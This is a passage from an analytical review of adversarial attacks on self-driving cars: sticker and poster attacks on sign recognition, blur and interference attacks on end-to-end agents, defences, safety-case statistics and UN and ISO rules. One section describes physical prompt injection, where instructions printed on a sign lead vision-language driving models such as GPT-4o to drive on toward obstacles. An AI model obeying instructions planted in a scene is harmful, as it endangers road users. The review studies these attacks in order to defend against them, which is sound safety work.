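The team chose SimLingo because it was the only driving model available to them that stopped properly at stop signs. A hiding attack on any of the others would have meant little. The scoring may partly explain why the others didn't stop properly. The CARLA driving score, which *AD²* (2026) uses to measure attacks, multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.8 for running a stop sign or 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A model that misses one stop sign therefore keeps 80 per cent of its score, which also makes a successful hiding attack look mild.

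Patches also do less damage than attacks that can alter every pixel of every frame. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a single patch used in all scenes led to a collision rate of 13.6 per cent, compared with 38.4 per cent for attacks on whole frames.

### Is the memory a defence?

Car makers probably added the memory for convenience, so that the driver can still see the speed limit after a lorry has blocked the sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues conclude that the memory makes it easier to defend against hiding attacks but harder to defend against appearing attacks. An attacker who learns of it can switch from hiding signs with stickers to making false ones appear with posters.

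Requiring the car to recognise a sign more times before remembering it would make appearing attacks less likely to succeed, but hiding attacks more likely. The table shows each attack's chance of success for different numbers of required recognitions. It continues the example of ten independent moments, with a hiding attack that has a 0.9 chance of working at each moment and an appearing attack that has a 0.1 chance.

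| Recognitions required | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 65% |
| 2 | 74% | 26% |
| 3 | 93% | 7% |

Letting the car forget a sign that it can't find again at close range has a similar drawback. The car would discard false signs that it detects only from a distance, but a sticker that hides a real sign only at close range could then make the car forget that sign after recognising it.

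The rule could vary by sign, though. Missing a stop sign is usually worse than stopping for a false one at low speed, so a car in a town could remember a stop sign after a single recognition. For a 5 km/h limit on a motorway, the car could require many recognitions and agreement with a map before remembering it, because such a limit is very unlikely and sudden braking there is dangerous. An attacker could still plant a false stop sign in a town, but the likely result is a needless stop at low speed.

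## Do the defences carry over to models that see, read and plan in one network?

Some defences carry over, but mostly against attacks that distort the image. An end-to-end driving network turns sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking, so a defence that checks labels may have none to check. An attacker can also target driving models that process language by printing an instruction on a sign. In tests on street photographs, such signs changed the model's decision in 81.8 per cent of cases. A model can follow the sign even after describing the danger correctly.

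### From a list of objects to an action

In a modular system, a perception network $f$ turns the sensor data $x$ into a list of objects, and a planner $\pi$ turns the list into an action $a$. An end-to-end network $g$ does both jobs, and engineers train it as a whole:

$$a = \pi\big(f(x)\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad a = g(x)$$

If a modular car fails to stop at a stop sign, engineers can check whether the list contained the sign. The parts of $g$ exchange long rows of numbers instead, and it is hard to tell which numbers represent the sign. The output doesn't help much either, because many slightly different paths can be equally safe.

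Vision-language driving models replace separate perception, prediction and planning with reasoning in ordinary language, as *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) explains. DriveLM, for example, takes images from six cameras, works through a chain of questions such as whether there is a pedestrian ahead, and then outputs an action such as "brake". Developers hope such models can handle rare situations for which nobody wrote a rule, such as a road worker holding up a handwritten sign.

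### Blur, interference and ghost objects

In *AD2*, a 2026 paper for the computer-vision conference WACV, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues attacked two end-to-end agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. One attack blurs the image, as sound waves can by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. Another adds coloured strips like those from electromagnetic interference. The third adds a faint pattern, of at most 4 or 8 brightness levels, that makes detectors report "ghost" objects. The attacks targeted only the cameras, and the attacker could not query the agents.

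The table shows some of the CARLA driving scores, which combine route completion with penalties for offences.

| Attack | Frames attacked | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | All | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur | Every 4th | 18.0 | 26.1 |
| Blur | Every 11th | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects, 4 levels | All | 23.4 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects, 4 levels | Every 4th | 1.1 | 70.0 |
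| Strong interference | All | 0.3 | 60.0 |
| Strong interference | Every 4th | 100 | 12.6 |

Constant blur cut the scores by 98 to 99.9 per cent. Even blurring every 11th frame, about twice a second, seriously degraded Transfuser's performance, although the tracker in a modular system would normally compensate for single bad frames.

Very different driving failures can produce scores near zero. Under constant blur, Transfuser completed 65 per cent of the route, with penalties equivalent to about a dozen collisions with other vehicles. Under constant strong interference, it got stuck about 3 metres from the start, with no offences recorded.

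The smaller differences between scores mean little, because all the scores come from one route of 1,130 metres and Sahu and colleagues report no spread over repeated runs. Attacking fewer frames sometimes did more damage. Interfuser scored 100 under one form of interference, higher than its score without an attack, when it drove so cautiously that it timed out.

Sahu and colleagues say that caution, which comes from a separate safety controller, protected Interfuser from some of the damage. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) also found that modules outside the neural network can affect whether an attack works.

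### A detector that needs no labels

The AD2 detector checks the camera images for inconsistencies, so it doesn't need access to the driving agent's internals. It takes two successive frames from each of three cameras with overlapping views. A small network condenses each image into 64 numbers. One module then compares the three camera views, and another compares the successive frames. The output is "benign" or the name of one of the three attacks.

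On 4,450 test pairs from a different route, the detector made no mistakes and took 0.16 milliseconds per pair. But its training data contained the same three attacks. Two general anomaly detectors not trained on these attacks recognised the blur but could not tell ghost objects or interference from clean images. The detector raised no false alarms on 1,780 clean pairs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be 0.17 per cent, or about 120 an hour at 20 frames a second.

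Sahu and colleagues did not test their detector against an attacker who knows about it. They suggest that after an alarm the car could switch to a simple backup controller and park, but they leave this to future work. A printed patch would probably be harder for the detector to catch, because it looks much the same from two cameras and in two successive frames.

Printed patches can also mislead networks that output paths. In *Off the Rails*, a patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four planners on one recorded drive, while a random texture left their collision rates unchanged. Over many drives, though, one planner was hardly affected, with a collision rate of at most 3.7 per cent. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of making one patch that works in all scenes, since digital attacks badly harmed the same planner.

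### Instructions printed on a sign

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025; appeared at a 2026 IEEE security conference) used readable words on a sign instead of an optimised pattern. An automatic search chose the sign's wording and colours to work in many scenes. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights, but must be able to query the model and know its task.

The team put DriveLM's questions to two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and InternVL, rather than to a model trained for driving. They inserted the signs digitally into real street photographs. For a physical test, they printed signs and photographed them with the camera on a small robotic car that had an obstacle in front of it. They did not test a production vehicle. The table shows the percentage of images for which the model chose the attacker's action.

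| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street photographs used in the search | 6.2 | 81.8 | 29.4 | 54.7 |
| New street photographs | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Robotic car, sign to one side | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

InternVL was less obedient but also less reliable, since it often chose the dangerous action without any sign.

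Both models are now old, but a more capable model isn't necessarily safer. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of wearable devices, found that stronger reasoning does not necessarily protect a model against instructions in the scene. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), printed instructions succeeded in 27.0 per cent of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent with Qwen3-VL-32B.

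### Right about the scene, wrong about the action

In one example from the robotic car, GPT-4o identified the vehicle ahead and warned that moving forward could cause a collision. It then concluded from the sign that moving forward was safe. The model had identified every object correctly, so a better detector would not have helped.

The reason lies in how such models combine their inputs. Burbano and colleagues write the output as

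$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I),\, f_t(p)\big)$$

Here $f_v$ converts the image $I$ into rows of numbers, $f_t$ converts the owner's instructions $p$ into numbers of the same kind, and the language model $f_l$ writes an answer based on both. The design does not mark the owner's words as orders and words in the street as observations. A designer could not simply tell the model to ignore instructions it sees in the street, because the car must obey stop signs.

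### Which earlier defences still help

Patch filters are poorly suited to this attack because they detect unusual patterns, and black letters on a white board look like any other sign. In CHAI's tests, signs with well-chosen words but plain colours still made GPT-4o drive on in 66.2 per cent of cases. A filter that removed these signs would probably remove real ones too.

Filters still have a use against optimised patterns. *NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adapts the NutNet filter for a vision-language driving model called Dolphins. If the areas that the filter reproduces badly cluster in one place, the adapted version covers that place in grey. If they are spread across the image, it adjusts the text prompt instead.

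In tests by Peng and colleagues, the defence raised the average score on questions about traffic signs under patch attack from 52.5 to 56.3 out of 100. The attack was weak, since even its strongest version lowered the undefended score only from 55.6 to 50.9. The detector's F1 score was 73.9 per cent. They did not test readable instructions.

Masking carries over better in principle, since PatchCleanser's proof applies to patches containing words as well as optimised patterns. But the proof requires the model to give the same answer under every pair of masks. If a mask hides a distant pedestrian or a real stop sign, the right action changes, so the defence cannot certify scenes where the right action depends on a small object.

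Cross-checks with other sensors help when the danger is a solid object. LiDAR would still measure the obstacle in front of the robotic car, regardless of the text on the sign, and a separate emergency brake could act on that measurement. But LiDAR could not be used to check whether an instruction to turn left was genuine.

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes a defence for robot arms that compares the camera image with the robot's own measurements of its position. Under patch attacks, one model completed 0 to 7 per cent of tasks without the defence and 42 to 73 per cent with it. A car could similarly compare its camera images with its wheel-speed readings, but this would not catch a false sign.

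Rejecting doubtful answers is less promising, because a printed instruction gives the model an apparent reason for its choice. Checking the written reasoning may not work either. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) studied NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which output both reasoning and a path. They corrupted the spelling and word order of the text commands but not the camera images. In closed-loop simulation, this shifted the path in up to 72 per cent of runs, but changes in the reasoning were only weakly related to changes in the path. Simple rules for cleaning up the text greatly reduced the problem.

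The model's reasoning may be more informative when the attack is a sign. In the study of robot planners, the reasoning referred to the printed text in 99.9 per cent of successful attacks. But it would also refer to a real sign that the car was obeying, so such a reference is not enough on its own to detect an attack.

### Telling good instructions from bad ones

One defence is to remove all text from the image. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested such a filter on an image-editing assistant in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, and it blocked every misleading instruction but also every helpful one. A car using this filter would be unable to read a "road closed" sign.

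*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) replaces only text that seems likely to influence the model's answer. It substitutes two unrelated texts in turn and checks whether the answers agree. On general vision-language models, this had a recovery rate of 67.9 to 75.0 per cent and a harm rate of 0.5 to 1.1 per cent. On the road, however, the text most likely to influence the answer is often a genuine speed limit.

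Chang and colleagues instead split the work into three calls to the model. The first lists all text and symbols in the image, the second judges whether they are helpful or misleading, and the third plans the action accordingly. Across seven wordings of the instructions, misleading instructions succeeded in less than 6 per cent of cases, and the assistant followed helpful ones in more than 80 per cent.

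There are only two driving examples. In one, the unprotected model followed an advertisement that told it to turn right, and in the other it ignored a "road closed" sign. The three-step version got both right. Three model calls may also take too long for a moving car. The judging step can reject an instruction that makes no sense in the scene, but a convincing fake "road closed" sign would look as legitimate as a real one.

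The method was weaker against optimised noise. An attacker who knew the model and used such noise still succeeded in 34 to 56 per cent of cases. Ordinary JPEG compression cut the success rate to 8 per cent or less, but it also removed nearly all the helpful instructions that the team had hidden in the same kind of noise.

### Checking the action

Burbano and colleagues argue that a car must judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its physical surroundings. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *GuardAD*, offer a partial way to do this by checking the proposed action against traffic rules. A separate perception system finds the road users, and rules state what follows, such as "if a cyclist is approaching in front, slow down or stop". To include developments over the last four time steps, GuardAD gives each possible set of constraints $Z$ a probability

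$$p(Z) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_k w_k\, n_k(Z)\Big)$$

where $n_k$ counts how often rule $k$ holds and $w_k$ is its weight. If the action breaks a constraint, GuardAD adds a warning to the prompt and asks the driving model again.

The test used recorded accidents involving pedestrians and cyclists, and GPT-4o judged whether the model's answers would lead to an accident. GuardAD lowered DriveLM's accident rate from 64.1 to 35.6 per cent without an attack, and from 81–83 to 51–53 per cent under three attacks. It made the model safer in general but removed little of the effect of the attacks, which raised the accident rate by 17 to 19 percentage points without GuardAD and by 15 to 17 with it.

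The accident rates reported for GuardAD and the systems compared with it need confirmation. The rates are given to two decimal places, yet all 15 rates under attack differ from the matching rates without an attack by a whole number of percentage points. This is very unlikely to happen by chance with averages of measured results.

In closed-loop simulation, GuardAD raised the share of successful routes only from 8.5 to 12.3 per cent. It also increased the average decision time from 1.36 to 1.77 seconds. A car at 40 km/h travels almost 20 metres in 1.77 seconds.

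A check of this kind could in principle stop a car that a printed sign has told to drive on, because the pedestrians ahead still trigger the rule. But the check depends on the separate perception system, which an ordinary adversarial patch might fool. GuardAD also leaves the final choice to the same driving model, which still sees the sign and could follow it again. Zhang, Yue and colleagues tried a version that simply forces the car to slow down or stop when it breaks a rule. This lowered the accident rate further, to 28.7 per cent, but the score for the driving task was 38.2, compared with 42.4 without any safeguard. The normal version of GuardAD raised that score to 52.2.

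## What can be claimed about the risk that remains?

A car maker can put an upper limit on how often the attacks in its own tests succeed, but that limit does not cover attacks invented later. The rules on automated driving do not solve this problem. The UN regulation of June 2026 relies mainly on the maker's argument that the car is safe enough, and the official summaries mention no maximum success rate for attacks.

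### What a safety case has to show

Engineers call such an argument a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, defines it as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. It is usually organised as a tree. Engineers start with a broad claim, such as "the car poses no unreasonable risk at junctions", and split it into narrower claims until each one rests on evidence. As evidence about a neural network, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists data quality checks, robustness evaluations and measurements of performance under varied conditions.

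One of the narrower claims might be that "when someone attacks a stop sign, the chance of a confident error is below $x$". To support it, the maker has to say which roads, speeds and lighting it covers, and define a confident error, for example as a wrong classification that stays above the car's confidence threshold for so long that the car can't stop in time.

The claim also needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues at the car-parts supplier Bosch wrote in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) that no threat model holds by default, so each maker must choose one and justify it. They considered attacks on the image data inside the car probably negligible and took stickers more seriously, so evidence that a network resists faint noise would do little to support a claim about stop signs.

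The value of $x$ has to come from a target for the whole car. Suppose the target allows at most one crash from attacked stop signs in 10 million hours of driving, the car meets an attacked stop sign once in 10,000 hours, and every confident error there causes a crash. Then $x$ is 1 in 1,000. In a city where the car meets one every 100 hours, $x$ falls to 1 in 100,000. The maker can only guess how often the car will meet attacked signs.

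### Tests without a failure

Suppose an attack fails in all $n$ independent trials. If its true chance of success per trial is $p$, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} \text{ for large } n$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. If the true chance were above the bound, a clean record would happen less than one time in 20.

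| Trials, all without a successful attack | Upper bound on the chance of success |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or 1 in a million |

If an attack fails in all three drives per pattern, the number used in tests of hiding attacks on cars on sale, it could still work more than half the time. If it fails in all ten runs, a common number in simulator studies, it could still work a quarter of the time. To show a rate below one in a million with real one-minute drives, a team would have to drive for 50,000 hours, or nearly six years without a break.

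If one attack succeeds in $n$ trials, the upper bound on the success rate rises to about $4.7/n$, so a team would need about 4.7 million trials to show a rate of at most one in a million.

Frames are not independent trials. If any two frames from the same approach have a correlation of $\rho$, then $m$ frames are worth roughly

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, the 45 frames that a car at 30 mph gets of a stop sign before it must brake are worth about 1.2 trials. A study that counts frames can therefore appear to have far more evidence than it has.

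A simulator could run three million trials, but the maker would have to show that simulated patches affect the network as real ones do. Willers and colleagues say it is very hard to show that synthetic data are valid, because images that look realistic to a person may still differ from camera images in ways that affect a network. The UN rules also require virtual test tools to meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026).

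After a software update, a retrained network may fail where the old one succeeded, so the old trials no longer support the claim. The maker can run recorded images through the new network, but a recording cannot show how the car would have moved if the network had classified an image differently. For related reasons, *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Hamon and colleagues, 2021), a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's research centre, recommends repeating robustness assessments throughout a system's life.

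### The attacker can switch to another pattern

Even three million failure-free trials of one sticker bound the failure rate for that sticker only. The danger at a sign depends on the most effective pattern the attacker can find, which may not be the one tested.

A team can cover several patterns at once by dividing the 5 per cent among them. For 100 patterns, each with $n$ clean trials, the bound that holds for all of them at once is about $7.6/n$. Getting that bound down to one in a million would take 760 million trials in total. That is already impractical, and a sticker with a grid of only 20 by 20 black or white squares allows $2^{400}$ patterns, a number with 121 digits.

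Testing a random selection of patterns does not solve the problem, because a test in which no attack succeeds gives little assurance against an attacker who can make as many attempts as the tester did. Suppose an attack program generates a fresh pattern for each of 300 trials, and none succeeds. The 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is then 1 per cent. But an attacker can run the same program, try 300 patterns on their own car of the same model and keep any that work. If the true success rate is 1 per cent, the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. This follows from the definition of the bound, so it holds for any number of trials if the attacker makes as many as the tester.

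The attacker may also have a better program. Willers and colleagues noted in 2020 that new attacks had quickly defeated most known defences. They knew of only two approaches that still worked to some degree, adversarial training and a training method that uses a proof to limit the loss an attack can cause.

A certificate covers every pattern within its limit, but not larger stickers or the many signs that get no certificate. In those cases, a defensible claim has to be limited to named attacks. For example, a maker could report that 3,000 independent drives past stop signs, with patterns from five named methods adapted to the defence, produced no confident error. That would support a bound of 1 in 1,000 for this mixture of attacks on those roads. The maker would still have to judge whether other attacks would succeed more often, and should state in the safety case that this is a judgement.

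### What the rules ask for

Several standards and regulations are relevant to adversarial inputs, but they mostly prescribe a process. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) compares how the main standards treat the weaknesses of neural networks. The table draws largely on that comparison and adds the UN regulations.

| Document | Subject | Treatment of adversarial inputs |
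|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that arise without a fault, such as a sensor's limits | Covers robustness in general but does not explicitly mention neural networks |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Cybersecurity of road vehicles | Requires a threat analysis, which can include stickers |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Directly addresses lack of robustness and recommends robustness tests and redundancy |
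| ANSI/UL 4600 (2022) | Safety of autonomous vehicles | Explicitly names adversarial vulnerabilities |
| UN Regulation 155 | Manufacturers' management of cybersecurity | Lists threats, mainly to servers, communication, updates and data |
| UN Regulation 185 (2026) | Approval of automated driving systems | Requires a safety case, which can include attacks |

Neither Pavlitska and colleagues nor the official summaries of the UN rules report a maximum success rate for attacks in any of these documents. ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to the subject. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), a study of language models in cars, reports that the standard suggests "adversarial testing" and "robustness testing". But the study found these among the methods for value alignment (making a system's aims match people's), so they may not refer to sticker attacks.

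ISO/PAS 8800 also leaves the choice of $x$ to others. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that the standard assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for its AI. But according to the paper, this has not happened for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some situations and require the driver to take over in others.

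Kayashima, Kawaguchi and colleagues explain that ISO/SAE 21434, which uses ratings, requires engineers to base security measures on a threat analysis and a risk assessment. Pavlitska and colleagues applied this approach to a sticker that makes a network mistake a vehicle for empty road. They rated the impact as high because the attack could cause a crash, and the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. Together these ratings gave a high risk, for which they recommend adversarial training and greater physical robustness.

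Pavlitska and colleagues also ran the assessment used for ordinary safety hazards, which rates how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could prevent it. In a car without a driver ready to take over, nobody can correct the error, so it gets the worst rating for control. They acknowledge that all the ratings are their own judgement, not based on incident data or a panel of experts. Such an assessment can rank threats, but a rating such as "medium" cannot be converted into a probability.

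### The UN rules of 2026

The UN's vehicle forum adopted its rules on automated driving in June 2026. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that all the major car markets supported them and that the organisers expect them to take effect in January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the new rule as UN Regulation 185. A parallel global regulation with the same content covers countries outside the agreement that Regulation 185 falls under, such as the United States and China.

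A maker must have an audited safety management system, submit a safety case, monitor its cars on the road and record safety data. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on these duties than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety agency, summarises the draft under six headings, none of them specific to adversarial inputs. A safety case can still cover these inputs, and an inspector could ask why they were left out if it doesn't.

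The UN rules on automated driving apply only from Level 3 upwards (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). They don't cover driver assistance, so they exclude many of the cars that read signs today.

The standard of comparison is a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes this as a general concept, and manufacturers may choose how to apply it as long as they explain their choice. For adversarial inputs, the result depends heavily on whether the comparison covers only the attacked scene or all driving. A careful person reads a stop sign with a few stickers on it correctly almost every time, so a car that an attacker can fool fails the comparison at that sign. The same car could be much safer than a person when averaged over all driving, because attacked signs are rare and people make many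 other mistakes. A regulator who wants protection against attacks would have to require a comparison in the attacked scene.

The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles (EUR-Lex) requires manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risks "in the relevant scenarios". A manufacturer that leaves attacked signs out of those scenarios needs no evidence about them.

### Choosing a defence for a product

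Engineers who want to include a defence have little help in choosing one. Wainakh, Schwalbe and colleagues (2025), who include researchers from the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO and the University of Lübeck, reviewed 78 methods in *Defenses against Evasion Attacks in the Eyes of Automotive Industry*. They derived their criteria from industry standards and the particular needs of cars, and grouped the defences by stage of the product life cycle.

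This differs from the usual academic grouping by technique. An engineer needs to know, for instance, whether a method requires retraining or can be added to a finished network. Wainakh and colleagues criticise earlier surveys for concentrating on differences in method without connecting them to industry requirements. They also say that more complex perception systems and new security standards have widened the gap between research and practice. The engineers' association IEEE (2026), which published the review, adds in its summary that researchers have not evaluated some technical details of the defences well enough to pick the best one for a given use.

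A defence must be fast and stay accurate on ordinary inputs, but *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that adversarial training and filters generally reduce both speed and accuracy. Few methods are fast enough and also resist informed attackers, as the benchmark of patch filters showed.

### Is a sticker worse than a missing sign?

Some engineers doubt that the threat deserves this much effort. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) reports that many practitioners see adversarial examples as more a performance problem than a security one, and that ordinary software vulnerabilities seem more common in practice. Most published attacks target a single component and do not trigger complex behaviour in the whole car.

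The best support for this view is vandalism. Someone who wants cars to run through a junction can saw down the stop sign without knowing anything about neural networks. For a car that relies on its camera, a missing sign is at least as bad as a hidden one, while a car that has the sign's position on a map can cope with either.

A sticker attack lasts longer than removing the sign, because people can still read the sign and have less reason to report it. Suppose that 10,000 vehicles a day pass a stop sign, and that 100 of them are self-driving, with the same vulnerable network and no map. If the sign is missing, all 100 fail to stop, as do perhaps 1 per cent of the human drivers, for a total of about 200 errors a day. A sticker that works on 10 per cent of the self-driving vehicles' approaches causes 10 errors a day. If the road authority replaces a missing sign after one day, a sticker must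 stay up for more than 20 days to cause more errors.

The comparison with vandalism fails for other attacks. Vandalism such as sawing down a sign cannot make a pedestrian invisible to the car, or make the car classify a motorway poster as a 5 km/h limit while people see street art.

The main reason to take physical patches seriously, given by Willers and colleagues, is that they scale. One printed pattern can affect every passing car that uses the same network, without the attacker having to break into each vehicle, and anyone with the file can print it again elsewhere. According to The Korea Herald, robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025 to 8,000 vehicles, and the International Energy Agency forecasts between 700,000 and three million robotaxis worldwide by 2035. If many of them use the same network, their errors will occur together.

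Fleets can help the defender too. If the carmaker learns of a false sign from the first few cars, it can warn the rest or send them a software update. The damage then depends on how soon the first report arrives and how many places are under attack. Putting up a hundred posters on the same night would be much worse than leaving one up for a hundred nights, because the errors would happen before anyone could respond.

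Attacks are probably rare today, as the doubters argue, and their argument is strongest for stop signs. But little can be predicted from a low past rate, because the threat depends on people's motives and on how many cars share a weakness. Carmakers can take both views into account by asking what would happen if one pattern worked on the whole fleet, and by limiting the harm with maps, lower speeds and separate sensors.

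### Malicious use on public roads

The evidence contains no confirmed case of someone using an adversarial pattern to cause harm on a public road. In 2021, Dede and colleagues wrote that knowledge of attacks on AI in cars came only from theory and experiments in laboratories and controlled environments. They expected that to change quickly as automation spread, and urged the industry to prepare plans for handling incidents. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* reported in 2024 that people generally assume that real incidents with vision systems are benign.

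That assumption is hard to check. A car that misses a stop sign because of a sticker leaves much the same trace as one that misses it because of glare, and the 2024 paper describes forensic work on such attacks as difficult. The data recorders required by the UN rules would help most if they kept the camera images, because investigators could then run those images through the network again with the sticker removed.

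If 8,000 robotaxis each drove 10 hours a day for a year, they would cover about 29 million hours. If none met an attacked sign, the zero-failure bound would put the rate of such encounters below about one in 10 million hours. But if investigators recognised only one attack in 100, a record with no reported attacks could be consistent with a rate as high as one in 100,000 hours. Both evidence reports date from before the fleets doubled in 2025, so they cannot show whether attackers have become more interested since.
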